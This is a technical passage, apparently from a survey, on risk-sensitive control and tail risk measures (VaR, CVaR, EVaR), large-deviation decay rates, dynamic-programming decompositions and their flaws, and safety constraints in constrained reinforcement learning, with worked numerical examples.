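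Nagai's condition fails for every positive $\theta$ when the controls are bounded, because a bounded control contributes a term that grows only in proportion to the slope of $W$, while the risk term grows with the square of the slope. Arapostathis and Biswas (2019), in *Risk-sensitive control for a class of diffusions with jumps*, explain that mathematicians therefore turned from $W$ back to the eigenvalue equation for $\psi$.

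One approach assumes that the system is stable under every policy. In the version that Biswas and Borkar quote, the actions form a compact set and the noise acts in every direction. There must also be a positive function $\mathcal V$ of the state whose expected value, far from the origin, falls at a relative rate that exceeds $\theta c$ by an ever larger margin. The equation then has exactly one positive solution up to a constant factor, and a stationary policy is optimal if and only if it takes a minimising action at almost every point. Neither asymptotic flatness nor a bounded cost is necessary. For the ship with a fixed gain $k$, the best function of the form $e^{bx^2/2}$ has $b=k$ and falls at a relative rate of about $\tfrac12k^2x^2$. Since $\theta c=\tfrac12\theta(1+k^2)x^2$, the condition holds exactly when $\theta<k^2/(1+k^2)$. In this example it therefore covers every $\theta$ for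 which the criterion is finite, except the threshold itself. Arapostathis and Biswas extend the result to systems with jumps, provided the average number of jumps per unit time is finite.

Their 2016 paper removes the requirement that every policy be stable. It assumes instead that the cost is near-monotone, meaning that outside some bounded region the running cost exceeds the optimal growth rate by a fixed margin whatever the controller does. A policy that lets the system escape then pays more than the optimum. The actions must still form a compact set and the noise must act in every direction, but the cost can be unbounded and $\sigma$ can vary. If some stationary policy has a finite growth rate, Arapostathis and Biswas prove that the equation has a solution with $\psi$ above a positive constant $m$. Half of the optimality proof is then short. For a policy that takes a minimising action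 everywhere,

$$m\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\theta\int_0^Tc\,dt}\big]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\theta\int_0^Tc\,dt}\,\psi(x_T)\big]\ \le\ e^{\theta\Lambda T}\psi(x_0),$$

so its growth rate is at most $\Lambda$, with no assumption about stability.

Showing that no other policy does better is harder. Arapostathis and Biswas prove this among stationary policies. To include policies that use the history, they also assume that the coefficients and the cost are bounded and that the outward part of the drift fades with distance. For uniqueness, they require that any local increase in the running cost raise the optimal growth rate. Biswas and Borkar remark that this condition isn't easy to verify.

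*Ergodic Risk Sensitive Control of Diffusions under a General Structural Hypothesis* combines the two approaches for systems where neither assumption holds everywhere. It divides the state space into a region where the running cost grows without limit with distance and a region where the system returns quickly from far away whatever the controller does. In the first region, the relative growth rate of a function like $\mathcal V$ can be at most a constant plus $\theta c$ times a factor below 1. This factor matters because multiplying the exponent by a constant can determine whether the average exponential is finite, whereas in the ordinary average-cost problem rescaling makes a constant factor harmless.

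If some stationary policy also has a finite growth rate, the equation has exactly one positive solution up to a constant factor, and a stationary policy is optimal exactly when it attains the minimum in the equation. No history-dependent policy does better, a result that was new even when the cost grows in every direction. The proof adds a small multiple of a cost that grows in every direction, solves that problem, and lets the added term shrink to zero. The theorem still requires a compact action set, so it does not replace Nagai's for the linear example.

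The paper's motivating case is a service network with three classes of jobs and two pools of servers. If the cost includes both waiting jobs and idle servers, it is high when the network has far too many or too few jobs overall. The cost can stay low when a long queue in one class offsets a shortage in another, and the network's own dynamics then have to correct the imbalance. It is not known whether the network is stable under every policy, so the theorems that assume this cannot be applied.

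The paper also shows that, under the theorem's assumptions, the optimal growth rate tends to the lowest ergodic cost as $\theta\to0$ if policies whose average cost is arbitrarily close to that minimum have a finite growth rate for some small $\theta$. The ship with limited speed fails this condition because its growth rate is infinite however small $\theta$ is, even though its average cost can be 0.75 or less.

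## Expected value, exponential cost and tail measures on long horizons

Banks, regulators and many engineers assess rare losses with tail measures, which describe the worst fraction of outcomes. Some of these stay finite when the exponential criterion becomes infinite. For a nonnegative cost, for example, the average over the worst 5% of outcomes is at most 20 times the mean. But over a long run, tail measures and the exponential criterion are sensitive to different events and require different behavior from the controller.

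### Value at risk and its two relatives

Let $\alpha$ be the fraction of outcomes that counts as the tail, such as 5%. (Some papers quote the complement, 95%.) The value at risk is the lowest level that the cost exceeds with probability at most $\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C)=\min\{z:\ P(C>z)\le\alpha\}.$$

The conditional value at risk is the average cost over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. It also has a formula that is easier to optimise:

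$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\min_z\Big\{z+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C-z)^+\big]\Big\},$$

where $(C-z)^+$ is the amount by which the cost exceeds $z$, or zero if it doesn't. The value at risk is always one of the minimising values of $z$.

The entropic value at risk (EVaR) comes from the exponential criterion. For any $a$ and any $\theta>0$, Chernoff's inequality gives

$$P(C\ge a)\le e^{-\theta a}\,\mathbb{E}[e^{\theta C}].$$

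The right side equals $\alpha$ when $a=\mathcal{E}_\theta(C)+\frac1\theta\log\frac1\alpha$. Each $\theta$ thus yields a level that the cost reaches with probability at most $\alpha$, and the EVaR is the lowest of these levels:

$$\mathrm{EVaR}_\alpha(C)=\inf_{\theta>0}\Big\{\mathcal{E}_\theta(C)+\frac1\theta\log\frac1\alpha\Big\}.$$

Marthe and colleagues describe it as the best approximation to the value at risk that exponential moments can provide.

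In the earlier example, the choice is between S, a sure cost of 12, and R, which costs 10 with probability 0.999 and 1,000 otherwise. The table gives the three measures for R.

| Tail fraction α | 50% | 5% | 1% | 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value at risk of R | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| CVaR of R | 11.98 | 29.8 | 109 | 1,000 |
| EVaR of R | 173 | 538 | 751 | 1,000 |

At the 5% level, an operator who minimizes the value at risk or the mean, which is 10.99 for R, chooses R. An operator who minimizes CVaR or EVaR chooses S. The value at risk of R would still be 10 if the accident cost a million, because it depends only on where the worst 5% of outcomes begins. The accident makes up one fiftieth of that 5%, so the CVaR is $0.02\times1{,}000+0.98\times10=29.8$. The minimum in the EVaR formula occurs at $\theta\approx0.0071$, where the certainty equivalent is 117 and the second term adds 421,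 for a total of about 538.

The gap between 29.8 and 538 is easier to understand in terms of an opponent who changes the probabilities. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) describes both measures this way. The CVaR is the highest expected cost the opponent can reach without multiplying any outcome's probability by more than $1/\alpha$. The EVaR is the highest expected cost within a relative entropy of $\log(1/\alpha)$ from the original model. For R at the 5% level, the first opponent can raise the accident's probability from 0.001 to 0.02, and the second can raise it to 0.534. Relative entropy limits only the average logarithm of the probability ratio, so the second opponent can multiply one rare outcome's probability by several hundred.

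A limit of $1/\alpha$ on every ratio also limits the average logarithm to $\log(1/\alpha)$, so the CVaR never exceeds the EVaR. *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026) gives the full order, from lowest to highest, as the mean, the CVaR, the EVaR and the highest possible cost. The EVaR equals the mean at $\alpha=1$ and approaches the highest possible cost as $\alpha\to0$. The paper uses the second opponent to restate the question of how cautious a controller should be as one of how wrong its model might be. Its algorithm instead limits the opponent by Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move and so allows outcomes to which the model assigns zero probability.

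The exponential criterion and CVaR are also two cases of one formula. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz build their survey around the optimized certainty equivalent, which for costs is

$$\min_\eta\big\{\eta+\mathbb{E}[\ell(C-\eta)]\big\}.$$

The decision maker sets aside a reserve $\eta$ in advance and then incurs a penalty $\ell$ that depends on how far the cost differs from it. Taking $\ell(t)=(e^{\theta t}-1)/\theta$ gives the exponential certainty equivalent, and $\ell(t)=t^+/\alpha$ gives the CVaR. At the 5% level, the CVaR penalty rises at a constant rate of 20 per unit of cost above the reserve, with no credit for unused reserve. The exponential penalty gets steeper as the cost increases.

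### Coherent and convex measures

Philippe Artzner and three co-authors proposed axioms for risk measures in 1999. Written for costs, they require the following of a measure $\rho$:

- Monotonicity: if $C$ is at least as high as $D$ in every outcome, then $\rho(C)\ge\rho(D)$.
- Translation: adding a sure cost $k$ adds exactly $k$ to the measure.
- Convexity: $\rho(\lambda C+(1-\lambda)D)\le\lambda\rho(C)+(1-\lambda)\rho(D)$ for $0\le\lambda\le1$, so that mixing two exposures is never worse than the same mixture of their separate risks.
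- Positive homogeneity: $\rho(\lambda C)=\lambda\rho(C)$ for every $\lambda>0$.

A measure that satisfies the first three is convex, and one that satisfies all four is also coherent. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) classifies CVaR and EVaR as coherent, but not the value at risk or the exponential certainty equivalent, which fail for different reasons.

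Value at risk is not convex. Suppose each of two independent machines has a 4% chance of a breakdown that costs 100. At the 5% level, each machine alone has a value at risk of 0. The chance that at least one breaks down is 7.84%, so the pair has a value at risk of 100. Someone using this measure could hide the risk by assessing each machine separately. The CVaR is 80 for each machine and about 103 for the pair. The pair's CVaR is correctly below the sum of 160, because independent breakdowns rarely happen together.

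The exponential certainty equivalent is convex but not homogeneous. Doubling every cost has the same effect as doubling the risk parameter and then doubling the result:

$$\mathcal{E}_\theta(2C)=2\,\mathcal{E}_{2\theta}(C).$$

At $\theta=0.001$, R has a certainty equivalent of 11.69 and S costs 12, so the operator prefers R. If the costs of both options actually double, rather than just being expressed in different units, R has a certainty equivalent of 26.2 and S costs 24, so the operator prefers S.

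The difference comes from how each criterion restricts the opponent. The exponential criterion penalizes the opponent by $1/\theta$ times the relative entropy. Doubling the costs doubles the opponent's gain from a given change in the model but leaves the penalty unchanged, so the opponent distorts the model further. CVaR and EVaR instead set a fixed limit on the distortion and impose no penalty within it, so the same distortion remains the worst one however the costs are scaled.

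Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2024), in *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR*, count this dependence on scale among the exponential criterion's practical drawbacks. They also list the value at risk as coherent, but the example of the two machines shows that it isn't. Homogeneity isn't always desirable, however. A firm with fixed reserves may reasonably accept a small gamble and refuse the same gamble with stakes a hundred times larger, and no coherent measure allows both choices if the alternative to the gamble is also scaled up a hundredfold.

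### What a long run does to a tail measure

Let $A_T$ be the average cost per step over $T$ steps. If the running cost is bounded and all states of a finite chain communicate, $A_T$ converges to the ergodic cost $m$. The CVaR of $A_T$ then converges to $m$ as well, at every fixed level. To see this, put $z=m$ in the CVaR formula:

$$\mathbb{E}[A_T]\ \le\ \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(A_T)\ \le\ m+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[(A_T-m)^+\big].$$

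Both bounds tend to $m$. The worst 5% of long runs are hardly worse than the others, because good and bad periods largely average out within each run.

Chains A and B both have an average cost of 0.1, but their bad spells differ greatly in length. By the central limit theorem, the CVaR of the time-averaged cost at the 5% level is about $m+2.06\,s/\sqrt T$, where $m$ is the mean cost and $s^2$ is the long-run variance per step, so its gap from the mean shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$. After 10,000 steps, the CVaR is 0.106 for chain A and about 0.13 for chain B. After a million steps, it is 0.1006 and 0.1027. The growth rates at $\theta=1$ remain 0.159 and 0.906 however long the chains run.

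A difference in averages therefore outweighs any difference in tails on a long enough horizon. With the maintenance contract of 0.1 per step from the earlier example, chain A has a CVaR of about 0.206 after 10,000 steps. An operator using CVaR would choose B, although A has the better growth rate over a wide range of $\theta$. If the averages are equal, the CVaR of the total cost still differs between the chains, but the difference grows only as $\sqrt T$.

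The argument fails if the system can settle into different kinds of behaviour. For example, if a fair coin toss on the first day makes every later day cost either 0 or 20, the long-run average is also either 0 or 20, depending on the toss, and its CVaR is 20 at every level up to 50%.

The EVaR shows how the two kinds of criterion are related. Dividing the EVaR of the total cost $C_T$ by $T$ gives

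$$\frac1T\,\mathrm{EVaR}_\alpha(C_T)=\inf_{\theta>0}\Big\{\frac1T\,\mathcal{E}_\theta(C_T)+\frac{1}{\theta T}\log\frac1\alpha\Big\}.$$

At a fixed level $\alpha$, the second term shrinks as $T$ grows, so the best $\theta$ approaches zero and the result approaches the ergodic cost. For chain B at the 5% level, the best $\theta$ is about 0.017 for a horizon of 10,000 steps and 0.0019 for a million. An operator who keeps $\alpha$ fixed therefore becomes less risk-averse per unit of cost as the horizon lengthens.

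To keep $\theta$ away from zero, $\alpha$ has to shrink exponentially with the horizon. Setting $\alpha=e^{-rT}$ and letting $T$ grow gives

$$\min_{\theta>0}\Big\{\Lambda(\theta)+\frac r\theta\Big\},$$

which is the earlier bound for a model error of size $r$ per step. Over 100 steps, the earlier example's $r=0.0444$ corresponds to a tail of 1.2%, a level that a designer might well choose. Over 1,000 steps, it corresponds to a tail of about $5\times10^{-20}$. A fixed $\theta$ can therefore represent an ordinary concern about bad runs on a short mission and an extreme one on a long mission.

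### How fast the probability of a bad average falls

For a threshold $a$ above the ergodic cost, the probability that the average cost exceeds $a$ usually falls exponentially with the length of the run. The growth rate determines how fast. Applying Chernoff's inequality to the total cost gives, up to a constant factor,

$$P(A_T\ge a)\ \le\ e^{-T\,\theta\,(a-\Lambda(\theta))}$$

for every $\theta>0$. The best bound comes from the $\theta$ that maximises the exponent:

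$$I(a)=\sup_{\theta>0}\ \theta\,\big(a-\Lambda(\theta)\big).$$

For a finite chain whose states all communicate, the probability does fall at this rate. At the best $\theta$, the twisted kernel describes a chain whose average cost is $a$. A typical run of that chain is about $e^{-I(a)T}$ times as likely under the original model as under the twisted one. Such runs are the most likely way to reach the threshold, so the original probability cannot fall faster. The argument needs $\theta\Lambda(\theta)$ to be differentiable, as it always is for such a chain, so that some $\theta$ gives an average cost of $a$.

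The table applies the formula to the threshold $a=0.3$, three times the average cost of both chains.

| | Chain A | Chain B |
|---|---|---|
| Best θ | 1.35 | 0.057 |
| Growth rate at that θ | 0.186 | 0.179 |
| Decay rate I(0.3) per step | 0.154 | 0.0068 |
| Bound on the probability after 1,000 steps, starting in the good state | 2 × 10⁻⁶⁷ | 0.0011 |

The bound falls by a factor of ten every 15 steps in chain A and every 336 steps in chain B. Only a modest change would make chain B spend 30% of its time in the bad state. The probability of entering that state would rise from 0.01 to 0.02, and the probability of leaving it would fall from 0.09 to 0.047. For chain A to reach 30%, the probability of a bad step would have to triple and stay at that level throughout the run.

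A designer who knows which average cost $a$ would be intolerable can also use the formula to choose $\theta$, by taking the value at which the bound falls fastest. This value depends on the system as well as on the threshold. For $a=0.3$, it is 1.35 in one chain and 0.057 in the other.

If the growth rate is infinite, by contrast, the bound is useless, and the probability may fall more slowly than any exponential in $T$. This happens for the ship with limited speed. A single excursion to a distance of order $T^{1/3}$ takes time of the same order and adds a cost of order $T$, which is enough to raise the average over the whole run. The probability of such an excursion falls only like $e^{-kT^{1/3}}$ for some constant $k$.

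### Choosing a policy to avoid a bad average

A designer can also seek the controller that makes the probability of a bad average cost fall fastest as the horizon grows. Whether a run counts as bad depends on its whole cost, so this isn't an ordinary control problem. The exponential criterion makes it tractable, because the designer can find the lowest achievable growth rate for each $\theta$ and then choose the $\theta$ that gives the fastest decay.

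Nagai (2009), in *Poisson equations derived from certain H-J-B equations of ergodic type*, proves that this works for an investor in a market where returns depend on randomly changing economic factors. Let $G_T$ be the yearly growth rate of the investor's wealth in excess of a riskless bond, averaged over $T$ years. The investor wants the probability of $G_T\le\kappa$ to fall as fast as possible. Let $\hat\chi(\gamma)$ be the lowest achievable long-run rate of $\frac1T\log\mathbb{E}[e^{\gamma TG_T}]$ for a negative $\gamma$. Nagai's theorem is

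$$\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac1T\,\inf\log P(G_T\le\kappa)=\inf_{\gamma<0}\big\{\hat\chi(\gamma)-\gamma\kappa\big\},$$

where the first infimum is over investment strategies. With $\gamma=-\theta$ and growth counted as a negative cost, this is the formula for the decay rate again, with the optimal growth rate in place of a fixed policy's.

The theorem holds for $\kappa$ between zero and the derivative of $\hat\chi$ at zero. For a negative $\kappa$, the problem is trivial because an investor who holds only the bond never falls short. Among other conditions, the theorem requires that the factors return from extreme values and that the rewards for risk grow with the factors' distance from zero. The hard part of the proof is showing that $\hat\chi$ is differentiable, which Nagai does by differentiating the ergodic HJB equation with respect to $\gamma$. In general, the best strategy depends on the time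 left as well as on the factors. Under a further condition, a strategy that depends only on the factors achieves the same decay rate.

With constant returns, the calculation is elementary. Take the earlier stock, which returns 4 percentage points a year more than the safe asset with a volatility of 20%. Holding everything in the stock maximises expected growth, at 2 points a year above the safe asset. Suppose the investor wants to avoid averaging less than half a point. Then

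$$\inf_{\theta>0}\Big\{0.005\,\theta-\frac{0.02\,\theta}{1+\theta}\Big\}=-0.005,$$

and the minimum is at $\theta=1$, for which the best fraction in the stock is one half. Over 100 years, the probability of falling short is 16% with half the wealth in the stock and 23% with all of it. The shortfall is still far from rare after a century, because a decay rate of 0.005 a year is very slow. The limit identifies the better strategy here, but $e^{-0.5}\approx0.61$ would be a poor estimate of the actual probability.

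### Why CVaR of total cost needs a budget

On a fixed horizon, a designer may want to minimise the CVaR of the total cost directly. Ordinary dynamic programming cannot do this, because whether the cost of one step falls in the worst 5% of runs depends on the costs of the other steps.

Suppose an operator receives a repair bill of 500 with probability 0.05 and nothing otherwise, and then chooses between S and R. At the 5% level, always choosing S gives a CVaR of 512, and always choosing R gives 520. The best plan is to choose S if there is no bill and R if there is one, which gives a CVaR of 510.99. Once the bill has arrived, the run is in the tail whatever happens next, so only its average cost matters and the operator should choose R, which has the lower mean.

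The best action thus depends on past costs even though the options are the same. The plan is also inconsistent over time, because an operator who has paid the bill and then applies CVaR to the remaining cost alone prefers S, at 12, to R, at 29.8. The original plan requires the operator to be cautious when past costs are low and indifferent to risk when they are high. Under the exponential criterion, the bill does not affect the choice.

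The formula for CVaR as a minimum over $z$ provides a repair. For a fixed $z$, the controller only has to minimise the expected excess over $z$. Let $b$ be the budget that remains, which starts at $z$ and falls by each cost the controller pays. Adding $b$ to the state, as Bäuerle and Rieder do with the running total, restores the recursion:

$$W_t(x,b)=\min_u\sum_yP(y\mid x,u)\,W_{t+1}\big(y,\,b-c(x,u)\big),\qquad W_T(x,b)=(\Phi(x)-b)^+ .$$

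The designer then chooses the starting budget that minimises $z+\frac1\alpha W_0(x_0,z)$. In the repair example, a starting budget of 12 works. S uses up exactly this budget unless there is a bill, in which case the budget is already at $-488$ and every further unit of cost counts equally.

Hau and colleagues credit this approach to Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott's 2011 paper, among others, and confirm that it is correct. However, it again needs a larger table. If daily costs are whole numbers up to 1,000, a year's rental may require 365,000 budgets for every physical state. Marthe and colleagues warn that even small problems can become intractable when rewards take many different values. But $\alpha$ does not appear in the recursion, so one table covering all budgets works for every risk level.

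### The risk-level shortcut and its error

To avoid an unbounded budget variable, Chow, Tamar and colleagues proposed in 2015 to track a risk level between 0 and 1 instead. They started from a correct formula for a fixed policy:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\max_\zeta\sum_y\zeta(y)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha\zeta(y)/P(y)}(C\mid y).$$

An opponent replaces each next-state probability $P(y)$ with $\zeta(y)$, which can be at most $P(y)/\alpha$. The risk level then changes according to how much of the opponent's limit is left. To find the best policy, the method lets the controller choose the best action for each state and risk level. Hau and colleagues show that this step is wrong, no matter how finely the designer divides the risk levels.

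Their counterexample needs only one decision. Restated in terms of costs, with a constant added, it starts with a fair coin flip that leads to one of two states. Here $\alpha=0.5$, so CVaR is the average cost over the worst half of outcomes. In the second state the cost is 90. In the first, the controller chooses between a certain cost of 100 and a gamble that costs 150 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise. The worst half of outcomes averages 100 if the controller takes the certain cost and 114 if it gambles, so the lowest achievable CVaR is 100.

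Let $\zeta$ be the probability that the opponent gives the first state. The expected cost that the opponent can reach is

$$90+10\zeta\ \text{ with the sure payment},\qquad \min(90+60\zeta,\ 150-90\zeta)\ \text{ with the gamble}.$$

The faulty method takes the lower of these for each $\zeta$ and then the highest value over all $\zeta$. The result is 96, at $\zeta=0.6$, but no policy can achieve that value. The two actions are tied at this $\zeta$, so the method may return the gamble, whose true CVaR is 114.

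The method wrongly lets the controller respond to $\zeta$, which makes the result too optimistic. The opponent should choose $\zeta$ after the controller has committed to an action, because a policy is fixed before anyone knows which runs will turn out to be the worst. The exponential criterion avoids this error because the opponent is penalized at the same rate for relative entropy in every state, so its choice in one state doesn't change the problem in the others. Under CVaR, a single limit covers all states, so the opponent's best choice in one depends on the controller's actions in the others.

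In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, Godbout and Durand (2025) ask whether a better algorithm could fix the dual decomposition of static CVaR. They show that evaluation itself can go wrong when a policy depends on the risk level, because the levels at which the policy takes its actions may be incompatible with those the true worst case would assign. They also construct a process in which the best plans for initial levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all pass through the same state with a remaining level of 0.5, yet each requires a different action. A single policy that depends only on the state and remaining risk level therefore cannot be optimal at every starting level. They recommend training a separate policy for each level of interest.

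The value at risk does allow a version of the shortcut. A controller that must keep the total cost below $z$ with 95% probability has a 5% allowance for failure, which it can divide among the next states. It chooses both the action and this division with the same aim, so the order of the two choices does not matter.

A similar shortcut for EVaR fails even for a fixed policy. Hau and colleagues trace the error to a 2022 method that ties each next state's remaining level to $\alpha\zeta(y)/P(y)$, as for CVaR. Under EVaR's relative-entropy limit, the opponent uses some of the limit on the first transition and can distribute the rest among the later states in any way that keeps the average within what remains. Hau and colleagues give a correct formula for evaluating a policy, but the order of moves still causes problems for optimisation.

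### EVaR from a series of exponential problems

The definition of EVaR offers another way to optimise it. Both the choice of policy and the choice of $\theta$ are minimisations, so the designer can do them in either order:

$$\min_\pi\mathrm{EVaR}_\alpha(C)=\inf_{\theta>0}\Big\{\min_\pi\mathcal{E}_\theta(C)+\frac1\theta\log\frac1\alpha\Big\}.$$

The inner problem is ordinary exponential control, which needs no budget or risk level. Su and colleagues develop this approach for tasks that end at a random time. They assume that every stationary policy eventually reaches a cost-free final state, and allow both positive and negative costs. Under this assumption, a stationary deterministic policy is optimal for EVaR.

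Their algorithm solves the exponential problem for a finite list of values of $\theta$. Since the certainty equivalent never falls as $\theta$ rises, only the second term can improve between one value and the next. Spacing the values so that this term changes by $\delta$ at each step limits the total error to $\delta$. The lowest value must be small enough that the optimal certainty equivalent is within $\delta$ of the optimal mean.

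The minimisation over $\theta$ in the EVaR also avoids breakdown, because any $\theta$ for which the average exponential is infinite gives an infinite value and cannot be the minimiser. For the earlier system, which incurs a cost of 1 per step and stops after each step with probability one half, the average exponential is infinite for $\theta\ge\log2\approx0.69$. At the 5% level, the CVaR is 6.25 and the EVaR is 8.82, which is attained at $\theta\approx0.57$.

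Su and colleagues also warn against using a discount factor to represent random stopping. The two are equivalent for expected cost, but with risk aversion they can give very different values. A sure cost of 0.2 per step with a discount factor of 0.9 adds up to 2, whatever $\theta$ is. If the process instead continues with probability 0.9 after each step, the total also averages 2, but its certainty equivalent is 3.66 at $\theta=0.4$ and infinite for $\theta$ above about 0.53.

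The method is tested on a gambler who wins each bet with probability 0.68. The game ends when the gambler quits or reaches a capital of 7. At $\alpha=0.2$, the optimal policy is to quit immediately. At 0.4, the gambler bets one unit at a time but quits with one unit left, and so never goes broke. At 0.9, the gambler makes larger bets, accepting a higher risk of losing everything for a better chance of reaching 7. Each policy depends only on the current capital, which makes it easy to check.

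### Tail measures for systems that never stop

On an infinite horizon, the CVaR of the average cost reduces to the mean, so a designer has to apply the tail measure to something else. One option is to apply it again at every step, which keeps the recursion and permits a stationary policy. The opponent's limit then also resets at every step. If an operator takes R every day, this nested CVaR is 29.8 a day at the 5% level, however long the process runs.

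Renewing the limit can make the measure extremely cautious. At the 5% level, the opponent can multiply each transition probability by up to 20, enough to keep chains A and B in the bad state permanently once they enter it. Both chains therefore have a nested CVaR of 1 per step, the worst case. The opponent can also prevent the task that stops with probability one half from ever stopping, so the nested CVaR of its total cost is infinite. Su and colleagues make the same point about such tasks in general.

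*Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies another criterion, the CVaR of a single period's cost after the system has settled into its long-run behaviour. For a fixed threshold $v$, the designer replaces the running cost $c$ with $v+(c-v)^+/\alpha$ and solves an ordinary average-cost problem. The minimum of the optimal average cost over all thresholds is the lowest achievable CVaR. Because each policy has its own best threshold, the optimal cost may have several local minima as a function of $v$, so a search that adjusts the policy and the threshold together may stop at a local optimum.

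This criterion separates the two plant policies that the long-run average could not. The policy that costs 10 every day has a CVaR of 10, while the one that usually costs 9 but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of costing 1,009 has a CVaR of 29 at the 5% level. But Wang and colleagues point out that the criterion cannot distinguish isolated costly periods from clusters. Chains A and B both spend a tenth of their time in the bad state, so they have the same CVaR at every level. The criterion suits a system that can recover between bad periods, but the growth rate is more suitable when harm accumulates.

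The table compares the objectives for finite systems with bounded costs. The entries for the average cost, growth rate and one-period CVaR hold if all states communicate under every stationary policy.

| Objective | What affects it | Is a stationary policy enough? | How to compute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run average cost | The mean only | Yes | Average-cost Bellman equation |
| Growth rate Λ(θ) | All deviations, including long bad spells of exponentially small probability | Yes | Eigenvalue equation |
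| Value at risk of total cost | The edge of the tail, not the losses beyond it | No, past costs matter | Add a budget or a failure allowance to the state |
| CVaR of total cost | The average loss in the tail; per step, it tends to the mean on long horizons | No, past costs matter | Add a budget to the state, then choose the starting budget |
| EVaR of total cost until a task ends | The whole distribution, weighted towards high costs | Yes, if every stationary policy eventually ends the task | Exponential problems for a list of values of θ |
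| CVaR applied afresh at each step | The worst transitions at every step, possibly up to the worst case | Yes, with discounting or if the value stays finite | Bellman recursion with CVaR in place of the mean |
| CVaR of one period's cost | How often costly periods occur and how bad they are, but not whether they cluster | Yes | Average-cost problems for a range of thresholds |

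## Safety constraints in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy by trial and error instead of computing it from a known model. A robot trained this way has a job to do and things it must not damage, and its designers rarely know how much work would justify a given amount of damage. They therefore often maximise the work subject to a limit on the damage. Limiting the average damage has the same weakness as minimising the average cost, so researchers have also tried limiting the probability of damage, the tail of its distribution and the expected value of its exponential.

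### Constrained Markov decision processes

A constrained Markov decision process gives each step a reward as well as a safety cost. Let $R$ be the total reward of a run, called the return, and $C$ its total safety cost. With a safety budget $d$, the problem is

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[R]\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \mathbb{E}[C]\le d .$$

The return is the one quantity here that should be high. Most methods replace the limit with a price $\lambda\ge0$ per unit of safety cost, which gives the Lagrangian form of the problem:

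$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\ \max_\pi\ \Big\{\mathbb{E}[R]-\lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[C]-d\big)\Big\}.$$

When the multiplier $\lambda$ is fixed, the constrained problem becomes an ordinary learning problem in which each step's reward is reduced by $\lambda$ times its safety cost. The learner raises $\lambda$ while the estimated mean safety cost exceeds the limit and lowers it otherwise.

Suppose a delivery robot begins each run by choosing one of three ways to work, and the budget is 25.

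| Way of working | Return | Safety cost | Lagrangian value at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10 | 0 | 22.5 |
| Steady | 20 | 25 | 20 |
| Reckless | 60 | 100 | 22.5 |

Steady work meets the budget and returns 20. But the robot can raise its mean return to 22.5 by working recklessly in a random quarter of its runs and carefully in the rest. The mean safety cost is then exactly 25, although the safety cost in one run in four is four times the budget. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, criticise the framework for allowing such mixtures of infrequent catastrophes and excessive caution. The budget doesn't limit the size of a catastrophe either. A policy with a safety cost of 25,000 in one run in a thousand, and none otherwise, also has a mean of 25.

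The example also shows why the Lagrange multiplier can be hard to settle. Below 0.5, reckless work has the highest Lagrangian value, and above 0.5 careful work does. Steady work is never the best choice. A learner that keeps adjusting the multiplier therefore switches between the two extremes. The safety cost averaged over training approaches the budget, but the final policy's safety cost may be 0 or 100. Some methods damp the swings, but at 0.5 the two extremes are only tied.

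*Constrained Policy Optimization*, which Joshua Achiam and three co-authors published in 2017, limits the safety cost without adding a penalty to the reward. It changes the policy in small steps and chooses each step so that an upper bound on the new policy's safety cost stays within the limit. Moghimi and Ávila Pires call it the seminal method of its type, but it still constrains only the mean safety cost.

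### Four ways to limit rare harm

Instead of limiting the mean safety cost, a designer can limit the probability of exceeding the budget, the CVaR, or the exponential certainty equivalent, or require the system to stay in a safe set. The table applies these constraints to three distributions of safety cost that all satisfy a mean limit of 25. In the last column, a run counts as safe only if its safety cost is zero.

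| Safety cost of a run | Mean | Probability of exceeding 25 | CVaR, worst 10% | Certainty equivalent, θ = 0.05 | Runs that stay safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, but 100 in one run in 10 | 10 | 10% | 100 | 55 | 90% |
| 0, but 10,000 in one run in 1,000 | 10 | 0.1% | 100 | 9,862 | 99.9% |
| 20, but 30 in one run in 5 | 22 | 20% | 30 | 22.4 | 0% |

If the designer allows a 5% probability of a cost above 25, only the policy with the rare cost of 10,000 passes. A CVaR limit of 25 excludes all three policies, but it treats a cost of 100 in one run in ten the same as a cost of 10,000 in one run in a thousand. An exponential limit of 25 excludes the policies with those two costs and accepts the one that often exceeds the budget slightly. A safe-set requirement suits harm that is unacceptable in any amount, and it ranks the policy with the cost of 10,000 first because that policy causes harm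 least often.

A CVaR limit is stricter than a probability limit at the same level. The CVaR is never below the value at risk, so keeping the CVaR of the worst 10% within the budget also keeps the probability of exceeding the budget at 10% or less.

Limits on the probability and the CVaR of a run's total cost require the controller to track how much of its budget it has used. A limit on the probability of leaving a safe set requires only a single flag. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) adds variables to the state that record whether the system has already left the set and whether it is leaving for the first time. A run has at most one first exit, so the expected number of first exits equals the probability of ever leaving. The probability limit therefore becomes a limit on an expected sum, and the Lagrangian applies again.

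### Turning an exponential limit into a probability limit

Chernoff's inequality, which led to the EVaR, also turns an exponential limit into a probability limit. The number $e^{\theta(C-b)}$ is at least 1 whenever $C\ge b$ and is never negative, so its average is at least the probability that $C\ge b$:

$$P(C\ge b)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\theta(C-b)}\big]=\exp\!\big(-\theta\,\big(b-\mathcal{E}_\theta(C)\big)\big).$$

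To guarantee a probability of at most $\delta$, the designer can thus require

$$\mathcal{E}_\theta(C)\ \le\ b-\frac1\theta\log\frac1\delta .$$

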